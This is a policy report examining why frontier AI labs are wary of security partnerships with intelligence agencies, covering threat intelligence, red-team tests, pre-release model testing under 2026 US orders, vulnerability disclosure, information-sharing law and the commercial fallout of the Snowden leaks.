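# Why frontier AI labs are wary of close security partnerships with intelligence agencies

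## What security help agencies offer AI labs, and what labs have asked for

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. A lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the limits the company sets for customers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

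Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely to steal from AI labs, so a lab's own government gets involved. Its security help can include warning the lab about attackers, testing its defences, checking its staff and advising its engineers. In this report, a security partnership means continuing help in which the lab gives the agency information or access in return. Labs have asked for much of this security help, but they also have reasons to keep the agencies at a distance. Those reasons matter beyond the labs because security help is one of the few things a government could offer developers in exchange for accepting common safety rules.

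### The agencies

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has two missions. It intercepts foreign communications, and it defends the networks that carry American military and classified information. Finding software flaws helps with both, because the agency can repair them at home and exploit them abroad. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), which drew on reporting by The New York Times, the agency has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos model in both roles, using it to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

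Companies deal with the NSA mainly through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses an AI security unit now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. According to the NSA's page on the unit, its purpose is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. A lab that sells a chatbot to the public is not among the unit's core clients.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and advises operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. It has no spying mission. Its red team, which simulates real attacks to find a system's weaknesses, is free to public and private organisations. Efficiency reviews in early 2025 reduced that team's staff, according to the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone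 and colleagues, 2025). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage and computer crime inside the United States, so a lab would probably call it after a theft.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian body in the Commerce Department that mostly tests models rather than company networks. In spring 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. An October press release from the NSA (2026) uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most accounts of its work with labs predate the change and use the old initials.

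Britain combines the two roles even more openly. Its National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and helps them respond to serious attacks, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

During 2026 the American arrangements shifted towards the intelligence agencies. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves it to the NSA's director to decide which models have hacking abilities serious enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer such models for government testing up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. When Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had no role in the order, the department declined to answer. The order also gives the Treasury a large role, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's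 Executive Order on AI Oversight* suggests this is because it may be one of the few departments with capacity left.

In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new White House task force on AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) goes as far as to call the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. A lab that wants the strongest help available will therefore be dealing with a spy agency.

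### Three kinds of help

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, contains the fullest official list of the help on offer. In it, the president gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, personnel vetting, joint security research, data-centre protection, and the sort of technical support that defence contractors already receive. Most of the debate is about the first three.

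Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how, and with what aim. Mitch and colleagues sort it by the decision it serves. Executives use strategic intelligence to judge whether a foreign state is targeting frontier models, and so how much to spend on defence. Operational intelligence describes a particular campaign and its methods. Tactical intelligence consists of details that quickly go out of date, such as the internet address an intruder is using. A private security team can collect much of the tactical intelligence itself, but it cannot intercept a foreign service's communications, as a state can, and learn of a plan before anyone has touched its network. Anne Neuberger, a former NSA chief risk officer, argues in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that labs lack an understanding of classified threat intelligence, while officials lack the labs' knowledge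 of the distinctive ways AI models fail.

Agencies can share classified intelligence with AI labs in two ways. They can give a few lab employees a security clearance, the government's permission for a named person to see classified information. Those employees can then read the full report, but only in a specially secured room, and they cannot repeat it to most of their colleagues. Agencies can also write a tearline, a version of the report with the secret sources removed. Mitch and colleagues sketch how a tearline might be used. Intelligence analysts write one about a phishing campaign against AI labs, and a lead agency sends it to the labs' security teams. The teams search their own systems for traces and report back, even if they find nothing. The agency then pools the answers, removes the company names, returns the result to the analysts, and sends further details to the labs that found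 something. Labs would get these more detailed warnings only if they told the government what was happening on their networks.

Government red teams have two claimed advantages over commercial ones, time and knowledge. Mitch and colleagues compare an eight-month CISA exercise, in which testers simulated a sophisticated state attacker against a civilian federal agency, with commercial engagements that typically last two to three months. The longer exercise is more realistic because a state's hackers may stay inside a network for months before they act. But the comparison uses only one government exercise and an average the researchers drew from commercial providers' websites, and a frontier lab could afford an eight-month commercial engagement.

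Some military red teams have knowledge that labs cannot buy. They work from classified reports on how Chinese or Russian operators behave, and can imitate those methods without revealing the source. But the government's red teams are short of staff, and the Defense Department already asks more of them than they can easily deliver. The big labs also have their own testers or hire outside ones.

Staff vetting helps guard against employees who steal or let someone else in. An employer can check references and public records, but only a government can search its own files for a candidate's links to a foreign intelligence service. Mitch and colleagues discuss three ways to make those government checks available to labs. One of them, the full security clearance, is open only to US citizens.

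### Why the highest level of security may need a state

Much of the case for government help rests on a five-level scale that RAND introduced in its 2024 report. Each level describes the attackers that a lab could probably stop. A lab at Security Level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 2 adds professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once, and Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 covers the routine operations of the leading state hacking organisations, and Level 5 covers their top-priority operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes Level 5 attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

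RAND built the scale from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers listed ways to steal weights, looked for real cases of each, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for attackers of different strength. The scores are rounded averages of the experts' opinions. That is a sensible way to study operations that attackers keep secret, but nobody has checked the levels against actual break-ins.

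In 2024, as SecurityWeek reported, RAND judged it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, which is what the top of its scale requires. Labs do not publish the level they have reached. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that most were at Level 2 or 3 and guessed that reaching Level 5 could take five years of research. In a later report on protecting algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, RAND thought that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures the lower levels require.

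People who think Level 5 needs government help usually have two reasons. The first is that if an attacker's methods are years ahead of public knowledge, a defender who has only public knowledge will prepare for the wrong attack, and only another state's agencies are likely to know more. The second is that a company pays the whole cost of its security, while much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on others, so a company racing its competitors will tend to spend too little on it.

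*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led the work on RAND's scale, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and buildings so that the country could reach Level 5 if it became strategically necessary. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues more bluntly that companies cannot deal with state attackers alone because they lack the government's tools and legal powers. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows that agency help would be enough, and the agencies have had serious leaks of their own.

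### What RAND found in 2025

Mitch and colleagues studied how government could get AI labs to adopt stronger security. They compared rules that already bind other American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, when a new administration was taking office and some federal officials were reluctant to talk. Relatively few of the 17 were current employees of AI labs, so the study is limited evidence of the labs' own view.

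From the industry cases, they concluded that security rules work when a capable body is in charge, the requirements are clear, compliance can be checked, and penalties or rewards are strong enough to matter. The electricity industry lacked the last of these for years. Its reliability standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them. In 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress gave the industry's own standards body the power to penalise companies that broke the standards.

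The researchers then set out four options for AI. Three are systems of common standards, run by a regulator, through government purchasing, or by the industry itself. The fourth, which includes security help, is voluntary cooperation without binding standards. They rate it lowest for security, because it reaches only the firms that choose to engage, and best for avoiding burdens on industry.

Interviewees also complained about the help that already exists, saying that the government's information is sometimes not actionable or relevant and that the number of agencies to deal with is confusing. One industry expert said that officials send too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too little of the broad assessment that would help an executive decide what to spend. The direct evidence for this is thin and rests largely on a single interview in March 2025, but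 older material is consistent with it. In a 2019 survey of IT staff whose organisations use threat intelligence, fewer than one in five named a government sharing programme as their main source.

Published security standards also have gaps. The researchers compared the 126 measures that RAND prescribes for Levels 2 to 4 with five sets of standards and found several measures that none of the sets covers in detail. A lab trying to follow the government's advice would therefore lack detailed guidance on those measures.

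### What the labs asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments for a national AI action plan, and both Anthropic and OpenAI responded by asking for closer ties. Anthropic's submission of 6 March, as Mitch and colleagues summarise it, called for classified and unclassified channels for sharing information and for "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies". Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances for people in the AI industry and for government standards for AI security, including for confidential computing, which protects data such as model weights inside the chip while the chip is using them.

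A week later OpenAI submitted its own proposals. Mitch and colleagues cite them alongside Anthropic's on clearances. They also cite OpenAI's idea that CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, could be the single point of contact between labs and government, but they thought CISA or the NSA might suit intelligence work better. The difference matters to a wary company because the NSA is an intelligence agency rather than a civilian standards body like CAISI.

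Labs have asked for information, clearances and standards. Mitch and colleagues recommend letting government red teams into lab networks, but they cite no lab that asked for this. Anthropic has, however, welcomed government testing of its models' safeguards. American and British government teams probed them, and one team found a flaw so serious that the company rebuilt its whole safeguard system. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that testers with deeper access can find subtler weaknesses and that governments bring "unique capabilities" to testing. Those teams were trying to make a model misbehave, whereas a red team that breaks into the company's network sees far more, including material unrelated to the model under test.

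Much of what the labs requested has since become policy, at least on paper. The July 2025 action plan included more threat-sharing and a dedicated AI centre for it, and the NSPM-11 memorandum added direct NSA involvement and the offer of vetting.

### Security help as an inducement

So far this help is open to any willing company, but governments could offer it only to developers that accept certain conditions. Suppose several developers form a coalition with common safety rules, and a rival stays out because the rules would slow it down. If the government shared its best threat intelligence and red teams only with members, the rival would have a reason to join. Governments already set conditions like this for cloud companies, which must meet federal security standards before they can sell to federal agencies and can lose their authorisation if they stop meeting them.

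Leaving other motives aside, a lab that is holding out will join if V > R + C, where V is the value of the help it can get only by joining, R is the burden of following the rules, and C is any further harm it would suffer only because it accepted the partnership. Raising C weakens the offer, just as reducing V does.

V is also smaller than it looks, because it excludes anything the lab could have without joining. NSPM-11's only condition on the company is that it be willing, so a lab could get the help today without joining the coalition. To change this, a government would have to be ready to leave labs that do not join exposed, which would be awkward because the theft of their weights by a foreign service would be a national concern too. The coalition could not make this threat by itself, since it does not control the agencies.

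Working with an intelligence agency has four main drawbacks for a lab. An agency that tests a lab's systems learns how they work and where they are weak, and Mitch and colleagues suspect this is one reason labs may hesitate to let government red teams in. Customers and staff may trust a lab less once it works with a spy agency, especially since Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the agency's surveillance secrets in 2013. Security clearances normally go to citizens, so classified work excludes many of the labs' foreign researchers. Voluntary cooperation may also become mandatory, a risk that the law firm Ropes & Gray sees in the voluntary scheme of June 2026 (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

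The labs have said very little in public about any reluctance. Their 2025 submissions ask for more contact, and the suggestion that they might turn red teams away is RAND's inference. The Council on Foreign Relations expects American labs to join the government's voluntary testing partly to head off tougher regulation, which is also an outsider's guess at their motives. Officials have said little more. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, mentioned "a lot of conversations" with frontier companies but did not name them. Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was about which military uses of its models it would allow, and the NSA obtained exceptions that let it use some of the models during the dispute.

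## What an agency can see once it is let in

A lab reveals very little by listening to a briefing about foreign hackers, but far more when it lets government testers break into its network or gives officials an unreleased model. In each case, the lab also has to consider what happens to the agency's notes, because an agency that spies as well as defends may have its own uses for them.

### Threat briefings

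In a briefing, the agency gives information to the lab. An official might tell the lab's security staff about a foreign service's attempts to recruit AI engineers. The agency learns who attended and, from their questions, roughly what worries them.

A lab reveals more once the agency wants information in return. The tearline scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch, for instance, depends on labs reporting back. They also list other information that labs and government could usefully exchange, including accounts of attempted break-ins, the results of security assessments that show weaknesses in how a lab trains or runs its models, and business plans that affect its exposure, such as a data centre abroad. A lab that began by receiving intelligence could end up giving the government a fairly good description of its weak points.

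The lead agency would hold each lab's individual answers. Even if it removes company names before passing them on, an analyst who knows the industry could probably identify the lab from a detail such as the type of chip, because there are only a handful of frontier labs. Removing names might protect a hospital, which is one among thousands.

### Red-team tests of the network

A red team usually starts with little more than a company's public web addresses and the names of some staff. It gets in by tricking an employee into revealing a password or by exploiting outdated software. From the first machine it compromises, the team looks for stored passwords and accounts with wider rights, then moves from system to system until it reaches its target. In CISA's eight-month exercise, the testers similarly compromised the target agency's network, then looked for routes into other systems.

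By the end of a security test, the testers know the network's layout, which accounts give access to which systems, and which intrusions the defenders missed. At a frontier lab, the obvious target is the model weights. RAND's list of recommended security measures includes regular attempts by an assessment team to reach the weights and copy them out, so a thorough test would go as far as the weights. The lab could plant a dummy file for the testers to steal instead, but they would still learn the route. They might also come across customers' conversations, source code and unpublished research on the way.

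The lab receives a report that ranks the most urgent repairs first. The testers also have their own logs and notes, and no public rule for AI labs sets how long the testers may keep these records or which colleagues may read them. Mitch and colleagues suggest that, with the lab's consent, the government could remove the names from the findings and use them to warn other developers. The NSA and CISA did something similar in October 2023, when they published common security mistakes from many assessments. But officials could also treat a poor result as a reason for tighter rules, or consider it when the lab next bids for government work.

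Mitch and colleagues give four reasons why labs may hesitate to let a government red team in. A lab may want to protect its intellectual property, it has privacy and data-protection duties, the test may disrupt its operations, and the weaknesses found may bring more government scrutiny.

Some of these risks come with any outside tester. A commercial firm can also crash a server, and it will see just as much intellectual property. But a lab could sue a commercial firm for a leak much more easily than it could sue an intelligence agency, and a testing firm that could not keep secrets would soon lose its clients.

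Privacy duties weigh more heavily when the tester works for a government. Contracts with customers abroad, or data-protection laws there, may require a lab to account for any access by a foreign state. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when an online service may hand over the contents of customers' messages, including to the government. How far the Act covers chatbot conversations is unsettled, so a cautious lab would put them off limits from the start. The risk of regulatory scrutiny arises only when the tester is the government, because a commercial firm has no power to regulate the company that hired it.

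### Tests of unreleased models

Officials test a model's hacking ability by giving it tasks such as finding a flaw in a program or planning an intrusion, and recording how often it succeeds. They learn what the lab's next product can do before its customers and competitors know. They may also test a version the lab would never sell. According to CAISI, developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, since refusals of dangerous requests would obscure what the model can do.

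How much of the model evaluators see depends on where it runs. If the lab keeps it on its own servers and gives them a login, they see only the answers, and the lab can see the questions. Classified tests cannot be run this way, because evaluators cannot type secret questions into an ordinary company computer. These tests need a facility that the government has approved for classified work. If the lab has none, the model must go to a facility run by someone else, who may then hold a copy of the weights. CAISI's agreements with labs allow for testing in classified environments.

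The government keeps the results. Under the White House order of June 2026, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may not see everything the government has learned about its own model. The agency may also want the results for its own use. An agency that breaks into foreign networks, for example, could use a test of a model's hacking ability to judge whether the model would help in its own operations. Three days after the order, the president's national security memorandum told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

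### The order of 2 June 2026 and the agreements with labs

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to prepare a system for testing models before release. They had to develop classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of how well a model can hack, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Before applying the threshold, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

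The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A lab can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the lab can volunteer it for the testing window of up to 30 days and help choose the trusted partners who receive it next. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The section rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models, but press reports that the NSA has slowed some unreleased models have raised doubts about how voluntary the system is.

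The order gives no detail on the confidentiality terms. Under its closing provisions, it also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a lab that wants an enforceable promise has to get it in a separate agreement. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the terms before opting in. It adds that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, because the benchmarks are classified. A developer from outside the United States could also face objections at home if it gave a model to an American spy agency.

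Two months later, on 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

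Nolan's sources described some of the terms. Labs would submit closed models, whose weights they don't release, in a form as close to launch as possible. The models would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would review them. Another reported term would limit employees' access to the models during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the lab's own employees. If so, a company could lose the use of its best model for up to a month. For a lab that relies on its newest model to write code and run research, losing access might do more harm than the evaluators learning any of its secrets.

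The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, federal agencies had been sued and critics were complaining about how little the agencies had revealed of their testing, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This secrecy is also awkward for the labs, because a company that has negotiated good protections cannot show them to a worried customer.

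CAISI's agreements are older, and they are with a civilian body. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that those with Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2024 and continue under updated memoranda. Three more signed in spring 2026 bring the number of labs to five. But evaluators from across government may also take part, and they regularly give feedback through an interagency taskforce on national security testing, according to CAISI's announcement. The NSA was a member of that taskforce when the Commerce Department set it up in November 2024.

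On 27 August Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland that "we want access to all the models", which goes further than the order. The testing programme covers only models with serious hacking abilities, and the White House had told developers that it would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it for security testing of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which he meant, or whether any lab had given the agency an unreleased model. He may have meant only that the NSA wants to try every model on the market as a customer, which need not expose any weights.

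### When the agency finds a flaw

Suppose an NSA red team finds an unknown flaw in a program that a lab uses to manage its servers. If the agency tells the program's maker, the maker issues a fix that protects the lab and everyone else who runs the program. Those users may include foreign ministries and military units that the NSA wants to spy on, so the fix also shuts the agency out of their networks. If the agency keeps quiet, it can keep using the flaw, but the lab stays exposed to any other country's hackers who find it. The agency could privately advise the lab to switch off the faulty feature, but each additional person who knows makes the flaw harder to keep secret.

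This conflict arises only when other people use the faulty product. A badly configured account, or a bug in code that only the lab runs, is no use for spying abroad, so the agency has no obvious reason to hide it. Much of what red teams find is like this, and the 2023 list from the NSA and CISA consisted of configuration mistakes. A lab could therefore expect to hear about most of its problems, but it would worry about the rare flaws in widely used software, which are the most dangerous.

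The US government decides what to do with such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. ("Equities" is Washington's word for the competing interests of different agencies.) An agency that discovers a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it for review by a board drawn from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Treasury. In weighing whether to disclose the flaw, the board considers how many people rely on the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, how useful it is for spying, and how it would affect American companies if the world learned that the government had kept it secret. In most cases the government is supposed to tell the maker about the flaw.

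A lab would find three weaknesses in this process. The NSA itself provides the board's secretariat. The process doesn't cover configuration mistakes, though this matters little for the reason just given. And if an agreement between the government and a private or foreign partner restricts disclosure, the agency that found the flaw handles it separately and reports it to the board's chair.

Published figures suggest that officials disclose much of what they find. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The figure does not show how serious the remaining flaws were, and a spy agency would naturally keep the most useful ones. The first public count from the government's review process covered the 2023 fiscal year, when the government disclosed 39 flaws. Ten of them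 had first come before the board in earlier years, so the government had presumably kept them secret for a time. It did not publish the number it was still keeping.

The best-known flaw that the NSA kept secret is the one behind EternalBlue, a method of breaking into computers that ran Microsoft Windows. According to The Washington Post, the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after it realised that someone had stolen the method, and Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017. The thieves published the method in April. In May, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the repair. The NSA does disclose some flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates and, unusually, allowed the company to credit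 it in public.

President Obama's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies had recognised the conflict in December 2013. It recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group argued that staff who have found a way into a system may be reluctant to see anyone close it. It also thought that a separate agency would get on better with private companies, and that defence depends on their cooperation. It wanted the government to generally fix newly discovered flaws, and to use them for spying only in rare cases, briefly and with senior approval.

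The NSA instead merged its spying and defensive directorates into a single operations directorate in 2016, arguing that both kinds of work need the same skills. In 2019 it created a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave defence its own leader and public face again, but still under the same director as the spying work.

Defenders who work beside attackers learn what attackers can do. This is a good reason to keep the NSA's offensive and defensive missions together, and it is also why labs want the agency's help. An independent defensive agency would have less reason to hide a flaw, but over time it might also know less about the methods a Level 5 attacker would use. A lab therefore cannot easily draw on the NSA's knowledge without exposing itself to the agency's other interests.

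The June order adds another place where the missions overlap. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. Participating companies may bring flaws that are still unrepaired. The order does not limit what the NSA may do with what it learns there, and it does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. AI models can now find flaws much faster than people can, so the number of decisions is likely to grow well beyond what a board that normally meets once a month can handle carefully.

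### Evidence from other firms

AI labs have had little time to show how they behave, but the government has been inviting companies in other industries to share cyber information for a decade. The main programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, began in 2016. It lets companies and agencies exchange technical signs of attack for free, such as the internet addresses that hackers use. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) that the number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024, while federal participants fell from 52 to 18.

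The volume of information participants shared has swung even more, from about 12 million items in 2020 to 800,000 in 2022 and 10 million in 2024. The recovery mostly came from one cybersecurity company, which joined in March 2024 and supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants.

The inspector general attributed the decline to CISA doing too little to recruit and keep participants, so these numbers don't prove that companies distrust the government with their secrets. Only ten of the 135 participants approached gave the inspector general their views. They thought the service useful, but the companies best placed to explain the decline had already left. The clearest sign of distrust came from inside the government. CISA blamed part of the collapse between 2020 and 2022 on a federal partner that had stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, according to FedScoop's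 *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

Companies may also have left because they got little value from the information. In the 2019 survey of IT staff that Mitch and colleagues cite, industry-run sharing centres did about as badly as government programmes, with 17 per cent naming one as their main source of threat information. If distrust of the state were the main obstacle, the industry's own centres should have done much better. The researchers do write that concerns about trust and data privacy often undermine such forums. But a hacker's internet address is far less sensitive than a map of a lab's network, so the programme's decline is weak evidence, in either direction, about how a lab would treat a red team.

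Better evidence comes from what companies ask of Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of the legal risks of sharing information. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the Act exempts what companies send from freedom-of-information requests, limits their liability and preserves legal privilege. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* also lists safeguards on regulatory use, which directly address the fear that findings will invite scrutiny.

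But the Act protects only "cyber threat indicators", meaning information that describes hostile probing or a security flaw, and defensive measures against them. An address that hackers use clearly qualifies, but model weights and customers' conversations do not. When a lab shares information with the government, its protection from lawsuits mostly depends on using the Homeland Security Department's channel. A lab that wrote straight to the NSA might lose that protection but would keep some others. Mitch and colleagues want Congress to make clear that the Act covers AI labs and flaws specific to AI. Ropes & Gray warn that companies in the new clearinghouse need to keep what they exchange within the Act's terms, and that a court might later order them to produce the data.

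As of the beginning of December 2026, the Act is in force until 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and since then Congress has extended it for short periods and at times let it lapse. A February 2026 extension ran to the end of September, and *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the current one as a stopgap.

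At the start of November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law into the annual defence bill. The House's version contained one, but the Senate's did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has tied his support to new limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech.

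Legal risk probably affects what companies share, since they lobby this hard for protection from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that the lapses leave companies unsure whether they can rely on the law when they plan. Information a company shared before a lapse stays protected, but information it shares during one may not be. That uncertainty would make it hard for a lab's lawyers to approve a standing arrangement with an agency.

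### Ways to limit the exposure

Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the government's testers work openly with the lab's defenders. The two sides would first agree on the purpose of the test, the systems it may touch and what will happen to the findings. The defenders can see every step, stop a tester who is about to open customer data, and learn the testers' methods.

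This deals well with disruption and privacy. But a test the defenders know about cannot show whether they would have noticed a real intruder, which is the main thing a long covert test measures. The testers would also learn more about how the lab detects break-ins than they would from outside. And if the agreement puts the weights off limits, the route to them may go untested.

A lab could instead deal only with civilian agencies, with CISA testing its networks and CAISI testing its models. Neither agency spies, so neither has a reason of its own to keep a flaw secret. The idea has some support in Congress. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The act would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership.

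Information a company gives one agency can reach others. Under the 2015 Act, the Homeland Security Department has to pass the indicators it receives to other departments, including Defense, of which the NSA is part. According to DHS OIG, the company's name stays hidden unless the company consents. CAISI brings in evaluators from other agencies, according to its announcement. A civilian agency could promise not to share what it learns, but it would then probably have to work without the classified knowledge that makes government testers useful, because an agency that lends its methods will want to know what they found.

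The June order already includes nondisclosure terms, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without authority. Both offer some protection against leaks to competitors but less against use inside the government, which may worry a lab more. A good agreement would let the agency use its findings only to help the lab, set a date for deleting the testers' logs, and require the agency to report any new flaw to the maker of the faulty product.

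That last term needs careful drafting. Agreements with private partners can restrict disclosure under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so a badly worded promise of secrecy to the lab could give the agency grounds for not telling the maker. The lab would also struggle to find out whether the agency had kept its word, because the use of a flaw against a foreign network is secret. A contract would not have kept EternalBlue from criminals either, since thieves stole it from the NSA.

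## What the Snowden disclosures cost technology firms

An AI lab can negotiate with an intelligence agency over test logs and deletion dates, but its customers will never see most of those terms and will know only that the lab works with the agency. Customers of the largest American internet companies were in the same position in June 2013, and analysts have been trying to measure the damage to those companies ever since. Most of the companies were obeying legal orders and had not asked for security help, so their experience is an imperfect guide to what an AI lab should expect. Google's dealings with the NSA after a break-in in 2010, and those of the security firm RSA, are closer comparisons.

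### PRISM and the companies' denials

On 5 June 2013 The Guardian reported that the telephone company Verizon was giving the NSA records of its customers' calls, showing who rang whom, when and for how long. The next day The Guardian and The Washington Post described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA collected emails, photographs, documents and other stored data from nine internet companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, Facebook and Yahoo. Both stories came from Snowden's documents.

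The companies gave the NSA data from particular accounts when the government ordered them to under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Yahoo had earlier fought this kind of order in court and lost. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, described the process in much the same way. The government sends a company an identifier such as an email address, and the company must supply the messages that go with it. The first reports had said the NSA was tapping directly into the companies' central servers, which the companies denied.

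The companies were right on the main point, that the NSA had no direct access to their servers, but it did them little good. Because the orders were secret and a company could not publish how many accounts it had handed over, customers could not tell whether "no direct access" meant that the NSA took a great deal or very little. PRISM was the NSA's internal name for the program, so a company could supply data to it and truthfully say it had never heard of PRISM, but the denial sounded evasive. Two years later, *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches* (Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues, 2015), a study of the companies' share prices, still described the NSA as having had direct access to the servers.

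### The forecasts

Cloud computing firms, which rent out storage and computing power over the internet, were clearly vulnerable because they held foreign customers' data. Two months after the leaks, Castro (2013), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* that American cloud providers would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. He took existing forecasts of the market outside the United States and assumed that by 2016 American firms would have lost an extra 10 percentage points of market share in the low case and 20 in the high case.

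| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud market outside the US ($ billion) | 75.9 | 84.8 | 113.9 |
| American share expected before the leaks | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| American share, low estimate of the damage | 80% | 73% | 65% |
| American share, high estimate of the damage | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Loss, low estimate ($ billion) | 3.8 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| Loss, high estimate ($ billion) | 3.8 | 8.5 | 22.8 |

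Castro's 10 and 20 points were guesses. He admitted that the data were thin and relied on a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran among its members in June and July 2013. Ten per cent of the respondents outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56 per cent said they were less likely to use one. CIO, a trade magazine, gave the number of foreign respondents as 207, so about 21 people had cancelled a project. The respondents answered within weeks of the news, and someone who cancels one project may well buy from the same supplier a year later.

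Castro's baseline also assumed that American firms would lose market share without the scandal, as foreign rivals grew. Even in his high case, their foreign revenue stays at around $60 billion a year, so the $35 billion loss is growth they would have missed.

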